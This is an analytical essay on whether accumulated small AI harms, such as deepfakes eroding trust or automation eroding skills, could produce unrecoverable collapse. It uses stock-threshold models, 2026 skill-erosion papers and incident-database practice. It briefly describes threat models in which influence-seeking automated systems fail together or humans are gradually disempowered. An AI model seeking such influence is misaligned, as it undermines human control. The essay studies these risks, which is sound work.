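# Can Small AI Harms Add Up to an Unrecoverable Catastrophe?

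## What does it mean for small harms to add up to a catastrophe?

Writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns single large events, such as an engineered pandemic, a war between automated arsenals, or a machine that nobody can switch off. Fewer writers ask whether AI could do comparable damage through many smaller harms, none of which would seem catastrophic at the time. Economists had a version of this idea in the 1960s, and writers on human extinction had another by 2002.

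Faked videos show how small harms can add up. Suppose someone circulates a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe, a week before she stands for re-election. A reporter finds the original footage, the mayor publishes her diary for the day of the supposed bribe, and most people who saw the video soon learn that it is false. She may have lost a few votes. Now suppose thousands of such videos appear every month, aimed at mayors, landlords, teachers and former husbands. The same reporter can check perhaps three of them. Viewers, who cannot check any, start to discount all recordings, so even a real video of a bribe no longer proves much. No single fake caused this loss of trust, and it happened even though the first one was properly debunked.

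The first video did a *bounded harm*, one whose damage is limited enough for those affected to absorb and repair. Thousands of videos together ran down a *stock*, which is something a society holds and draws on. Here the stock is the trust that lets a recording settle a dispute. Human skill and human oversight of AI are also stocks. Harms drain a stock, and repair refills it. The *repair capacity* consists of the reporter, the forensic analyst, the court that hears expert evidence, and the knowledge they all rely on. *Accumulation* is the buildup of damage when harms arrive faster than this capacity can undo them. It can happen even if no harm is worse than the one before.

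A shrinking stock might still settle at some lower level, with people a bit warier than before. The outcome is worse only if the decline reinforces itself. For example, newspapers pay for verification because readers care about the verdict. If enough readers come to assume that everything is fake, newspapers stop paying for it, and trust falls further even if nobody makes another fake video. A stock's *threshold* is the level below which it keeps falling unless conditions change. A *trigger* is a shock that a healthy system would survive but that pushes a weakened one past its threshold. Genuine footage of police firing on a crowd, on the night of a close election, could be a trigger. If people no longer trust recordings, they will argue about whether the police fired at all rather than who was to blame.

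*Unrecoverable* is harder to define. A loss is unrecoverable if the affected society has no means left to reverse it. If trust in video came back after ten years of expensive work on tamper-proof cameras, the loss was recoverable. It would be unrecoverable if, for example, there were no court, laboratory or newspaper left whose verdict the opposing camps would both accept, because any repair would have depended on one of them.

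If read strictly, though, the definition would never apply to anything. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate everyone. Her more useful case is a global dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of about 1% that somebody overthrows it. She thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe. The same tolerance makes sense for smaller losses, which should count as unrecoverable if every method of repair has almost no prospect of working. In another of her cases, the dictatorship is permanent but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else reasonably hopes it will end. A loss can be unrecoverable even if the people living with it never learn that it is.

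In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) drew a similar line between "endurable" and "terminal" risks. People can either recover from endurable risks or find ways of coping with them. This category is looser than bounded harm, because people can cope with a depleted stock without refilling it. Bostrom also sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and reserved the word "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. A *structural catastrophe*, an unrecoverable condition in how a society's institutions work rather than the damage from one event, need not be global. One country could lose the ability to settle facts while its neighbors kept theirs. Most of the literature, however, concerns humanity as a whole.

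### The accumulative hypothesis and the decisive view

The current form of this idea comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). Her *accumulative hypothesis* holds that smaller AI disruptions can weaken society until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse, which she illustrates with a scenario set in 2040. The opposing *decisive* view holds that an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a system far more capable than people.

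In a commentary on how humanity might survive advanced AI, the philosopher Vredenburgh explains the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks in terms of control. On her account, decisive risks come from agents who hold centralized control over some means of destruction, as with nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks come from the wide use of AI across politics, the economy and the military, where the systems are connected but nobody is in charge of the whole. Her claim about decisive risks looks too strong, because an accident can be as sudden as an attack, and Bostrom's class of sudden extinctions, which he calls "bangs", includes both. The important difference is that a decisive catastrophe results from a single abrupt event, while an accumulative one results from many causes and a slow loss of resilience.

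Both hypotheses can be true, but they differ on what would make people safe. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the danger from some future superintelligent system would recede, but the systems already in use would continue to cause whatever gradual harm they cause now. Vredenburgh makes roughly this objection to a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which a technical plateau is one of the ways humanity survives.

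The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and Greaves notes that he also means the loss to be permanent. Neither condition requires the loss to be fast, so the definition includes the slow route. Excluding it takes a further stipulation, in the spirit of the decisive view, that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. There are decent reasons to want this, since one can give an event a date and a probability and compare it with other events, which is hard to do with a gradual decline. But under this stipulation, a civilization that lost all its potential over sixty years, through ten thousand small failures, would not have suffered an existential catastrophe. That conclusion follows from how the term is defined, not from evidence about AI or societies. Rejecting the slow route on its merits requires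 arguing that societies repair such losses or that the losses level off by themselves, and those are empirical claims.

A defender of the stipulation could reply that a slow decline does contain a decisive event, the moment when the stock crosses its threshold. That would preserve the stipulation's wording, but the fake video that happens to push trust past the threshold is no worse than the one before it. Nobody watching would pick it out, including a forecaster looking for decisive events. Greaves gives a similarly odd example, in which someone helps a stranger across the road and, through a chain of unforeseeable accidents, the act brings about totalitarian rule a century later. She finds it at least arguably strange to call that act a catastrophe.

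Other definitions avoid the trouble. One of the candidates that Greaves surveys compares two times, t₁ and t₂, and asks how far the expected value of humanity's future has fallen between them. (Expected value is the value of each possible future, weighted by its chance and added up.) An existential catastrophe has occurred in the interval if

$$E_{t_1}[V] - E_{t_2}[V] > \alpha \, \big(E_{t_1}[V] - E_X[V]\big)$$

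where $E_X[V]$ is the expected value, as of t₁, if humanity went immediately and painlessly extinct, and α is a large fraction. The bracket on the right is therefore everything there is to lose. Greaves suggests 90% for α and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that humanity loses 2% of what remains of this amount every year. No single year comes anywhere near either figure. After 35 years more than half has gone, so with α at 50% the interval contains an existential catastrophe although none of its years does.

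Greaves herself leans toward a different definition, which ties catastrophe to a particular event and to the evidence an evaluator has. She finds it an unhelpful complication that the chances in the two-times version depend on the level of theory used to describe the world. This objection is about probability and gives no reason to think that slow losses don't count.

### Three claims under one phrase

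People who say that small harms "add up" may mean that the harms come to a large total, that they leave a system so fragile that a modest trigger breaks it, or that they produce a lasting bad condition without any trigger. Writers switch between these meanings, but an argument for one can give very little support to another.

The best-known account of how small decisions add up to a large result comes from Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell, who published "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" in 1966. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way into town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway shut the line in May 1959 because it did not earn enough, to the commuters' dismay. Travelers had only been choosing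 how to travel that day. Nobody had asked them whether they wanted to keep a train they could rely on in bad weather, and the railway had mainly their fares to go by when it decided whether to keep the line open. Everyone acted sensibly, but the result was one that nobody preferred. According to Living Economics' summary of Kahn's argument, the remedy is to present the alternatives to people as one big choice, which markets do not do and governments often fail to do.

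Johanna Thoma, another philosopher, finds a similar pattern in precautionary reasoning. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, a decision-maker should avoid policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI. A decision to deploy one more system adds almost nothing to the danger and brings real benefits, so the principle permits it, and may even favor it. Yet all such decisions together could be dangerous enough to call for caution. Knowing that the limit is close doesn't help, because the limit is vague and one more system never seems to make the difference. Vredenburgh notes that a decisive catastrophe can also come about this way, if each slightly more advanced system adds a little to the chance of extinction. In that case the probability of catastrophe accumulates, and society need not deteriorate before the catastrophe happens.

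Full recovery is also possible after a very large total of actual damage. Bostrom considers a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade to be horrible but endurable for humanity. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people to torture them and then dies, after which things return to normal. She suggests that a definition might require permanence to exclude such cases. So someone who shows that AI harms add up to an enormous total still has to show that people could not recover from them.

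Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is about fragility, and Vredenburgh models it on a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. For a long time this did no visible damage, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so bank failures did not prompt regulators to tighten the rules. Once reserves were low enough, a shock that the system would earlier have absorbed could bring it down. The example shows how a system can weaken unnoticed and why the size of the trigger explains so little. It is less useful for understanding an unrecoverable catastrophe, because the institutions that repair a financial system survived the crisis. Central banks were therefore able to adopt stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare under sudden losses.

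Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas had already argued for attention to fragility in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They thought research on existential risk focused on hazards such as asteroids and viruses and neglected how vulnerable and exposed a society is when one arrives, so it overlooked disasters that begin undramatically. Bostrom had raised a related concern in 2002, suggesting that people's sense of which futures are plausible may come from films and novels. If so, he argued, they should consider boring scenarios more likely and dramatic ones less likely. This possible bias is a reason to study slow catastrophes, but it is hardly evidence that they are likely.

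Bostrom also gave the earliest of these accounts of an existential catastrophe without a trigger. In what he called a "whimper", a civilization evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or survive only in traces. His main example was evolutionary competition that erodes human values, and he thought the only feasible way to avoid this might be to keep the process from starting. But a whimper happens to a posthuman civilization, whose members have gone far beyond present human capacities. He put stagnation in ordinary human societies in a separate category, the "crunch", which he judged much less probable than sudden extinction. So the 2002 paper describes a catastrophe without a trigger but does not apply the idea to anything like the present world.

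*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. In one, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing what they can measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profit, and they gradually lose the ability to get the harder-to-measure things they actually wanted. In the other, which fits the fragility claim, automated systems that have come to seek influence fail together during a crisis, and society cannot recover.

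*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for a catastrophe with no trigger, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. In one version of the scenario, people stay rich in absolute terms and the economy booms, while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. A running total of the damage might therefore stay very small, or even show a gain, until people could no longer change course.

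Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe don't make any of the three claims outright, but later writers use their terms. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they objected that discussions sort AI dangers into misuse and accidents, and so look only at the last step before a harm, when a person abuses the system or the system malfunctions. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives and the environment in which they make decisions. It covers sudden dangers as well, such as a military technology that makes a first strike more tempting. For the accumulative hypothesis, this category helps describe damage for which no one person or machine is to blame.

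The three claims need different evidence. In the case of faked video, a rising count of fakes is evidence only for the claim about the total. Evidence of fragility would have to show that shocks that used to have only temporary effects now do lasting damage. If trust kept falling while the supply of fakes held steady, that would be evidence of a decline that needs no trigger.

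## When does a sum of bounded harms stay bounded, and when does it not?

Capping the size of each harm does not cap the total, which also depends on how many harms occur, how quickly people repair them, and whether repair gets harder as the damage mounts. The short calculation below shows how these factors combine, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates for any real society.

If no damage is repaired, N harms that each do at most M units of damage do at most N·M units in total. A cap on M therefore caps the total only if N is also capped. For example, if a video platform's rules keep the damage from each fake video below 1 unit, a thousand fakes do at most 1,000 units of damage. If the platform then lowers the limit to half a unit, but better software triples the number of fakes, the maximum rises to 1,500 units.

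The one exception is harms that shrink fast enough, which can continue forever and still add up to a finite total. For example, if viewers grow warier and each fake does half the damage of the one before, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds twice the damage of the first. If the damage instead shrinks more slowly, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the total grows slowly but eventually passes any number.

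### Repair in proportion to the damage

Now suppose that reporters, courts and friends between them repair a fixed share r of the outstanding damage every year. If S(t) is the damage in year t, then

$$S(t+1) = (1-r)\,S(t) + \text{inflow}$$

If a fixed fraction r of the accumulated damage S is repaired each year, damage builds until the yearly repair, r·S, equals the yearly inflow of new damage. It therefore settles at inflow/r. With an inflow of 10 units a year and r = 0.25, it settles at 40 units, even if the harms never stop. Most societies live with ordinary fraud and vandalism in roughly this way.

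Doubling the inflow doubles the resting level to 80, and so does halving r. But halving r also slows recovery once the harms stop. At r = 0.25, half of the damage is gone in about 2.4 years, whatever the earlier inflow was. At r = 0.125, it takes about 5.2 years. A town that loses half its repair capacity therefore carries twice the damage and needs about twice as long to clear half of it. The damage clears in both cases, so nothing in this formula is irreversible.

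Assuming that repair removes a fixed share of the damage is optimistic, though, because a reporter can check only so many videos a month. Suppose repair removes a quarter of the damage each year, but never more than 12 units. If 10 units of new damage arrive each year, the total still settles at 40. If 13 arrive, repair eventually reaches its limit, and the total then grows by one unit a year for as long as new damage stays at that level. This growth is still reversible. If new damage drops back to 10 units a year, the total starts to shrink by 2 units a year.

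### A stock that regrows from what is left

In both versions so far, the repairers themselves come to no harm. Often they are part of the stock. Take the ability to read medical scans without software, which new radiologists learn from those who already have it. Let x be the stock of this skill, with 1 meaning that every post that could use the skill has someone who possesses it, and 0 meaning that nobody does. A simple equation for its change over time is

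$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g\,x\,(1-x) - h$$

The first term is regrowth. It contains x because skilled people do the teaching, and 1 − x because they can fill only the posts that lack the skill. The constant g sets the pace. The loss h is whatever drains the stock each year. Say that hospitals hand a fixed number of reading rooms over to software every year, and the staff in them fall out of practice. (Fisheries scientists use the same equation for a fish population under a constant catch.)

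Regrowth is fastest when the stock is half full, where it equals g/4, or 0.05 a year if g = 0.2 a year. The stock has a resting level and a threshold if hospitals take less than this, and neither if they take more.

| Yearly loss h | Stock rests at | Threshold | Smallest shock that tips it | Years for a small dip to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 4.5 |
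| 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 7.8 |
| 0.049 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 24.5 |
| 0.06 | nowhere | none | none needed | no recovery |

As the loss rises from 0.04 to 0.049, the resting level drops by only 0.15, which a hospital might blame on a few bad years of recruitment. But the smallest shock that would tip the stock shrinks by more than two-thirds. A pandemic that closed the training programs for a year could be harmless at a loss of 0.04 but tip the stock at 0.049.

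At a loss of 0.06 a year, a full stock falls to zero in about 51 years without any large event. If repair were instead proportional to the damage, at the same rate of r = 0.2, the damage would level off at 0.06/0.2 = 0.3 and the stock would stay at 0.7 indefinitely. The two calculations differ only in whether the repair effort shrinks along with the stock.

The path to zero is also misleading. The stock falls by 0.06 in its first year, and then the decline slows because regrowth picks up as posts become free. The stock takes about nine years to fall to 0.7 and another 33 to fall to 0.3, and at the slowest point it loses only 0.01 a year. Anyone watching would reasonably conclude that the loss was leveling off. The decline then speeds up again, and the last 0.3 is lost in about nine years.

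The equation also produces *hysteresis*, which means that the state of a system depends on its history as well as on the present pressure. With a loss of 0.04 a year, a full stock settles at 0.72, but the same loss wipes out a stock that has already fallen to 0.2. To save the depleted stock, hospitals would have to cut the loss below 0.032 a year, its current rate of regrowth, so returning to a rate of harm that used to be safe isn't enough.

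All of this assumes that the harm does not ease off as the stock shrinks. If hospitals instead converted a tenth of the *remaining* reading rooms every year, the loss would be 0.1·x. The stock would then settle at 0.5 and return there after any shock that left some of it, so there would be no threshold. Some real harms may work like this. For example, forgers have less reason to make fake videos as fewer people believe videos, which would protect whatever trust was left.

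### Recovery slows near the critical point

The last column of the table follows from looking at small disturbances. Call the resting level x\* and let u be a small departure from it. For small u the equation reduces to

$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx g\,(1-2x^*)\,u = -\,g\sqrt{1-\frac{4h}{g}}\;u$$

so a departure dies away exponentially at the rate g√(1 − 4h/g). With no loss, that rate is g itself. As h approaches g/4 the square root goes to zero, and recovery takes longer and longer. The same square root is the distance between the resting level and the threshold, so the stock recovers more slowly exactly as it becomes easier to tip. This makes slow recovery a possible warning sign, and the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought it to wide attention in a 2009 review. Kasirzadeh cites that review for her claim that small disturbances can have abrupt effects at critical thresholds, though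 she leaves the task of locating any threshold to others.

Slow recovery is an ambiguous warning sign even in theory. Under proportional repair, which has no threshold, a dip also takes longer to heal if the repair rate r has fallen. Slow recovery therefore shows that something is wrong with repair, but other evidence is needed to tell a weaker system from one that is close to tipping. The sign may also come too late. At a loss of 0.049, a small dip takes about 25 years to halve, and by then hospitals may well have pushed the loss past the threshold of 0.05.

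### A minimum viable level

As long as anything survives, stopping the harm is enough to allow recovery, though recovery can be slow. If hospitals stopped converting reading rooms when the skill had fallen to 0.01, then according to the equation, it would return to half strength in about 23 years and to 0.9 in about 34. Patients would suffer for a generation in the meantime.

For a loss to be irreversible, the stock needs a *minimum viable level* a, below which it shrinks even when nobody is harming it. One way to write this is

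$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g\,x\,(1-x)\left(\frac{x}{a}-1\right) - h$$

When x is below a, the last bracket is negative, so the skill declines instead of growing back. Suppose there are 1,000 posts for people who read scans unaided, one such person in twenty teaches, and a training program needs ten teachers to stay open. The program then needs 200 skilled people, so a = 0.2. If 250 are left and there is no further harm, the skill grows back. If only 150 are left, the program closes and nobody replaces those who retire, so the skill dies out even if hospitals have stopped using the software by then.

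The extra bracket speeds up regrowth when the stock is nearly full, so with g = 0.2 and a = 0.2 the critical loss is about 0.105, roughly double the earlier figure. In that respect it makes the stock less fragile. But it also restores the threshold in the case where the loss shrinks with the stock, and its main effect is to make some losses permanent.

The threshold a depends on where people can learn. Textbooks, recordings and retired staff willing to come back all lower it. Foreign teachers can raise the stock back above it, in which case the country's loss is expensive but recoverable. The loss is permanent only if all these sources fail, which usually means the skill has declined everywhere at once.

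A graph of the stock also can't directly show whether a loss is permanent. With a = 0.2 and no harm, a stock at 0.21 gains less than 0.002 in a year and one at 0.19 loses about as much, so a doomed stock and a recovering one look the same for a long time. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failure to recover by a chosen date does not show that a loss is irreversible. Anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why each realistic route to recovery would remain unavailable.

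### Recent models of AI and human ability

In 2026 several groups published models in which AI use tips a population into lasting dependence. All the models have thresholds, but they differ in whether people could recover by giving up AI, which is what matters for irreversibility.

The most developed example is the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In this model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also produce a little general knowledge that everyone can use. An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice removes much of the reason to study. Each person is better off taking the advice, so nobody suffers a harm that they would report, but people add less to the shared stock of general knowledge while a changing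 world keeps making old knowledge obsolete. Under some conditions, the stock can settle either at a high level or at zero. More accurate AI widens the range of starting levels from which the stock falls to zero, and beyond a certain accuracy it can no longer settle at the high level.

Whether the stock X can collapse completely depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its rewards. The disutility of effort e is e^α/α, so a lower α means a stronger response. When X is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If α = 1.2, that power is 2.5. Halving the stock then cuts the effort needed to a quarter but the effort people make to less than a fifth, so the stock keeps shrinking. If α = 1.3, their effort falls only to about a third, and the stock recovers. Total collapse is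 possible only if α is below 1.25. At 1.25, a 1% drop in the reward for effort already cuts effort by about 4%, so total collapse requires people to be very responsive.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this responsiveness. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues had partly allowed for that in an extension where AI generates some knowledge, so that some general knowledge remains in the collapsed state. The critique cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. That fits the model's mechanism, but a decline with no threshold would look the same at this stage.

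A summary from the MIT Stone Center recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild the stock above its tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The loss therefore looks recoverable, but only if the moratorium begins before the stock falls below a minimum viable level. Zero remains a trap even after everyone switches the AI off, because the condition that makes it a trap depends on α and not on the AI's accuracy.

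*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) has the same layout for what it calls adaptive capacity: a stable state at zero, a stable high state, and an unstable threshold between them. The threshold meets the high state at a critical intensity of AI use. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the stocks are fluid reasoning and accumulated knowledge, each of which supports the other. In a version that assumes AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge, the stable state and the threshold merge when machine capacity reaches 11.98 on the model's own scale, and beyond that no positive level of knowledge can last. Collapse is possible in both models given the feedback they assume, but neither result is evidence that the feedback exists.

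*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents two models of people who choose between working alone and working with AI, and who tend to copy peers who do better. Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. The simpler model treats everyone as having average skill, and fully skilled unaided work is worth 1. As the benefit of AI slowly rises, the population keeps working unaided until that benefit reaches about 0.925, then switches abruptly to AI. If the benefit later falls, people do not switch back until it is down to about 0.325. The second model tracks each person's skill. When skills adapt about as fast as people change their habits, the two switching points move to about 0.96 and 0.79, because people who still work alone have kept their skill and are worth copying. Most of the hysteresis (the gap between the switching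 points) therefore came from the averaging. This is a reason for caution about any model that follows a single average stock, including the equations above.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, found that the point at which a population returns to unaided work depends on how fast people relearn a skill, not on how fast they lose it. In his basic model, a population that relies on AI goes back only if the benefit of AI falls below 0.32, or below 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. Faster loss makes it easier to tip a population that could go either way. He also simulated a temporary boost that raised the benefit from 0.6 to 1.2 and then ended. Such a boost could come from a period of low prices, which nobody would call a harm. After a boost of 15 time units, none of his 20 simulated populations stayed with AI. After 16 units 30% did,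 and after 17 all of them did. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, 17 units is about four months.

Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, and by "locked in" he means only that a population stayed in the same state until the simulation ended. A larger reason to doubt permanence is that in both models, anyone who practices alone regains full skill without a teacher. If AI became unavailable, or its value fell far enough, everyone would recover. The models therefore contain hysteresis but no minimum viable level below which skill could not recover.

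Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do claim irreversibility. In their model, learning depends on the capability H that a person still has:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha\,(H+0.01)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, α is now the pace of learning, and β is the pace of forgetting. The 0.01 is what someone with no capability could still learn from training. The paper puts the time to recover from zero at around 100/α and says that even removing the AI completely would not restore the skill. Both claims conflict with the paper's equation. When D is zero, capability rises from nothing to one half in about 4.6/α, because each bit of relearning speeds up the next. At a learning pace of 0.2 a year, that takes 23 years instead of 500. Capability can therefore regrow slowly from the little that remains, and people stay in the low state because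 they keep delegating.

Park and colleagues also identify a tipping point. In their simulations, human capability falls from 0.59 when AI is 85% as capable as a human expert to 0.16 when it is 90% as capable. They measure this ratio with test scores, on which GPT-4 had reached 86% by March 2023. But scores on a medical or bar exam are a poor guide to how much of a doctor's or lawyer's work people will hand over to AI. They also fitted the rate of forgetting in each of four fields, including medicine and aviation, to a single observed decline, which, as they acknowledge, leaves no data to test the fit. The 85% figure is therefore best read as a property of the simulation.

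### Repeated exposure to one disaster

Small risks can also add up without wearing anything down. If a disaster has a chance p of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With an annual probability p of 1%, the cumulative chance of disaster passes 50% after 69 years. A society that has been lucky for 68 years still has all its skills, recovers from setbacks as fast as ever, and faces the same 1% danger next year. This differs from a slow decline, although people often describe both as risk "building up". A rule that prevents the disaster removes the whole risk, but such a rule would do little for a society gradually losing a stock such as skills to harms that are each certain and minor.

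Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative hypothesis to greenhouse gases and to the buildup of nuclear weapons. The greenhouse gas comparison fits well, since each emission adds to a stock that alters the climate. A larger nuclear arsenal may raise the yearly chance of war, but it doesn't weaken cities until a war starts, so that comparison fits less well.

Her hypothesis needs both processes, because a declining stock changes p. In the radiologist example, suppose that shocks of at least size s strike with a yearly probability of e^(−10s), so big ones are rare. At a yearly loss of 0.04, only a shock of 0.45 or more can tip the stock, and the chance of one is about 1.1% a year, or 11% over a decade. At a loss of 0.049, a shock of 0.14 is enough, and the chance rises to 24% a year and 94% over a decade, even if the stock recovers fully between shocks. Someone who estimated the danger from the frequency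 of past disasters would miss nearly all of this increase, because shocks of any given size are no more frequent than before.

### Harms that share a cause

So far the harms have been independent of one another. Suppose that 100 hospitals use AI to read scans, and each has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they use different systems that fail independently, about five hospitals fail in a typical year, and the chance that 20 or more fail in the same year is about one in ten million. If they all use the same system, and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still five failures a year, but all 100 hospitals fail in one year out of twenty, on average, and none fail in the other years.

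Under simple proportional repair, the timing of harms hardly matters in the long run because the average damage depends only on the average inflow, but timing matters a great deal if the skill can't recover below some threshold. If a loss of 0.04 a year is spread evenly, the skill settles at 0.72. A single loss of 0.8 every twenty years has the same average but would take a full stock down to 0.2. If the minimum viable level is 0.25, the first such loss is permanent.

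A common cause can also disable those who would repair the damage. When one hospital fails, its neighbors can lend it staff, but not if they are failing too. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if essential institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may no longer be isolated, and that backups help only if they still work under the conditions that caused the failure. Shared causes also affect any estimate that multiplies probabilities. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but could all fail as often as one time in ten if they share a cause.

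Correlated harms are at least more likely to prompt a response. A hundred hospitals failing on one morning would be a national scandal, and people would act on it, whereas five failing each year would get little attention beyond a line in an annual report.

### What a real case has to show

Small AI harms can cause an unrecoverable loss by this route only if repair depends on the stock they deplete, such as trust or skill. A fall in that stock does not show this dependence, because the stock would also fall before levelling off if repair rose in proportion to the damage. Better evidence would be that places with less of the stock left also replace less of it each year.

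The harms must also continue at a rate near or above the stock's maximum regrowth rate, and must not slow as the stock shrinks. That rate is hard to estimate, but an investigator can at least ask whether the people or companies causing the harm would have any reason to stop.

The stock must also have a minimum viable level, and it should be possible to name what closes when the stock falls to that level, such as the last training program or the last laboratory whose findings both sides of a dispute accept. Outside sources such as archives, retired experts or other countries must be unable to rebuild the stock. This is the most demanding condition, and most of the 2026 models either leave it out or assume it holds. A case that meets the other conditions but not this one is a long and damaging decline that people could still choose to reverse.

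## Why do incident reports and legal thresholds miss harm that builds up?

To tell whether a society is losing trust or skill faster than it replaces them, an investigator needs records that track their levels over time. Most records of AI harm instead cover individual incidents, each ranked by severity, an approach called *per-incident classification*. Recent American laws on catastrophic AI risk work in much the same way. This approach suits a plane crash, which has a date, a wreck and a list of victims, but it works poorly for a slow decline because the choice of what to count as one harm also determines which harms people can see.

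The number of incidents in a database depends on how its editors divide up the harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children ended up in foster care, and the government eventually resigned. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, has one entry for all of this, just as it has one entry for Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the experience of running the catalog, finds no clean way to divide the scandal up. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. The editors could also have treated the harm to each family as a separate incident, which would have added thousands to the count instead of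 one.

### What counts as an AI incident

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. Some harms to society at large also count. One entry concerns reports that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result, although it is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed. Paeth and colleagues call such entries perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare with others.

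The editors have similar trouble with disinformation campaigns, which contain many separate harms but run for years. They can give a single fake, such as a deepfake of the Ukrainian president's wife, its own entry if journalists have covered it in enough detail. If journalists describe only the wider campaign, it becomes the entry instead. The number of entries about Russian disinformation therefore depends partly on how reporters covered it.

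A second catalog, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), defines an incident more narrowly, as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public" and that takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A catalog that follows this definition would record the sudden failure of a weakened system but leave out the years in which it weakened.

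The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the widest of the three definitions in 2024. Under it, an incident can be an "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm directly or indirectly, so thousands of faked videos could count as one incident. But the OECD's own monitor finds cases by crawling the web for news reports (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). It is likely to record a series of small harms as a series only if a journalist has already noticed the pattern.

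### Two studies that name the gap

Researchers who work with these catalogs know about the problem. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two of them coded each incident for the type of output, who was harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. They trained together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The team left out the OECD's monitor because software fills it automatically and its definition of an incident is broader.

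Their largest group of failures concerned how people used the systems, above all malicious use, which contributed to 198 incidents. They attributed only three incidents to the resources that AI consumes. They acknowledge that a ranking like this can't show which harms matter most, because both catalogs define an incident as a single event and so are unlikely to include harms that accumulate without one. Their examples are global warming and the loss of critical thinking, which researchers can measure only over months or years.

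Li and colleagues' coding rules further narrowed the range of harms recorded. A system trained on copyrighted art may infringe a copyright today and lower the value of human artists' work over the next decade. They coded only the first kind of harm because they considered the second speculative. That choice is defensible in a field that changes so quickly, but it means the data leave out any signs of a slow decline that an incident contains.

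One harm that built up slowly did get recorded. Several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online submission portals. No single bad story did noticeable damage, and an editor could reject each one. The harm became visible because the magazines closed their portals on a particular day. A new category, "overburdening ecosystems", had to be added for cases of this kind.

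In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 1,331 incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. For each incident, they recorded one harm to individuals, one harm to the wider population and one main failure. After a pilot, two team members coded the cases independently. On a sample of 150, their agreement about the category of harm was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. By the usual convention, that level of agreement supports only tentative conclusions.

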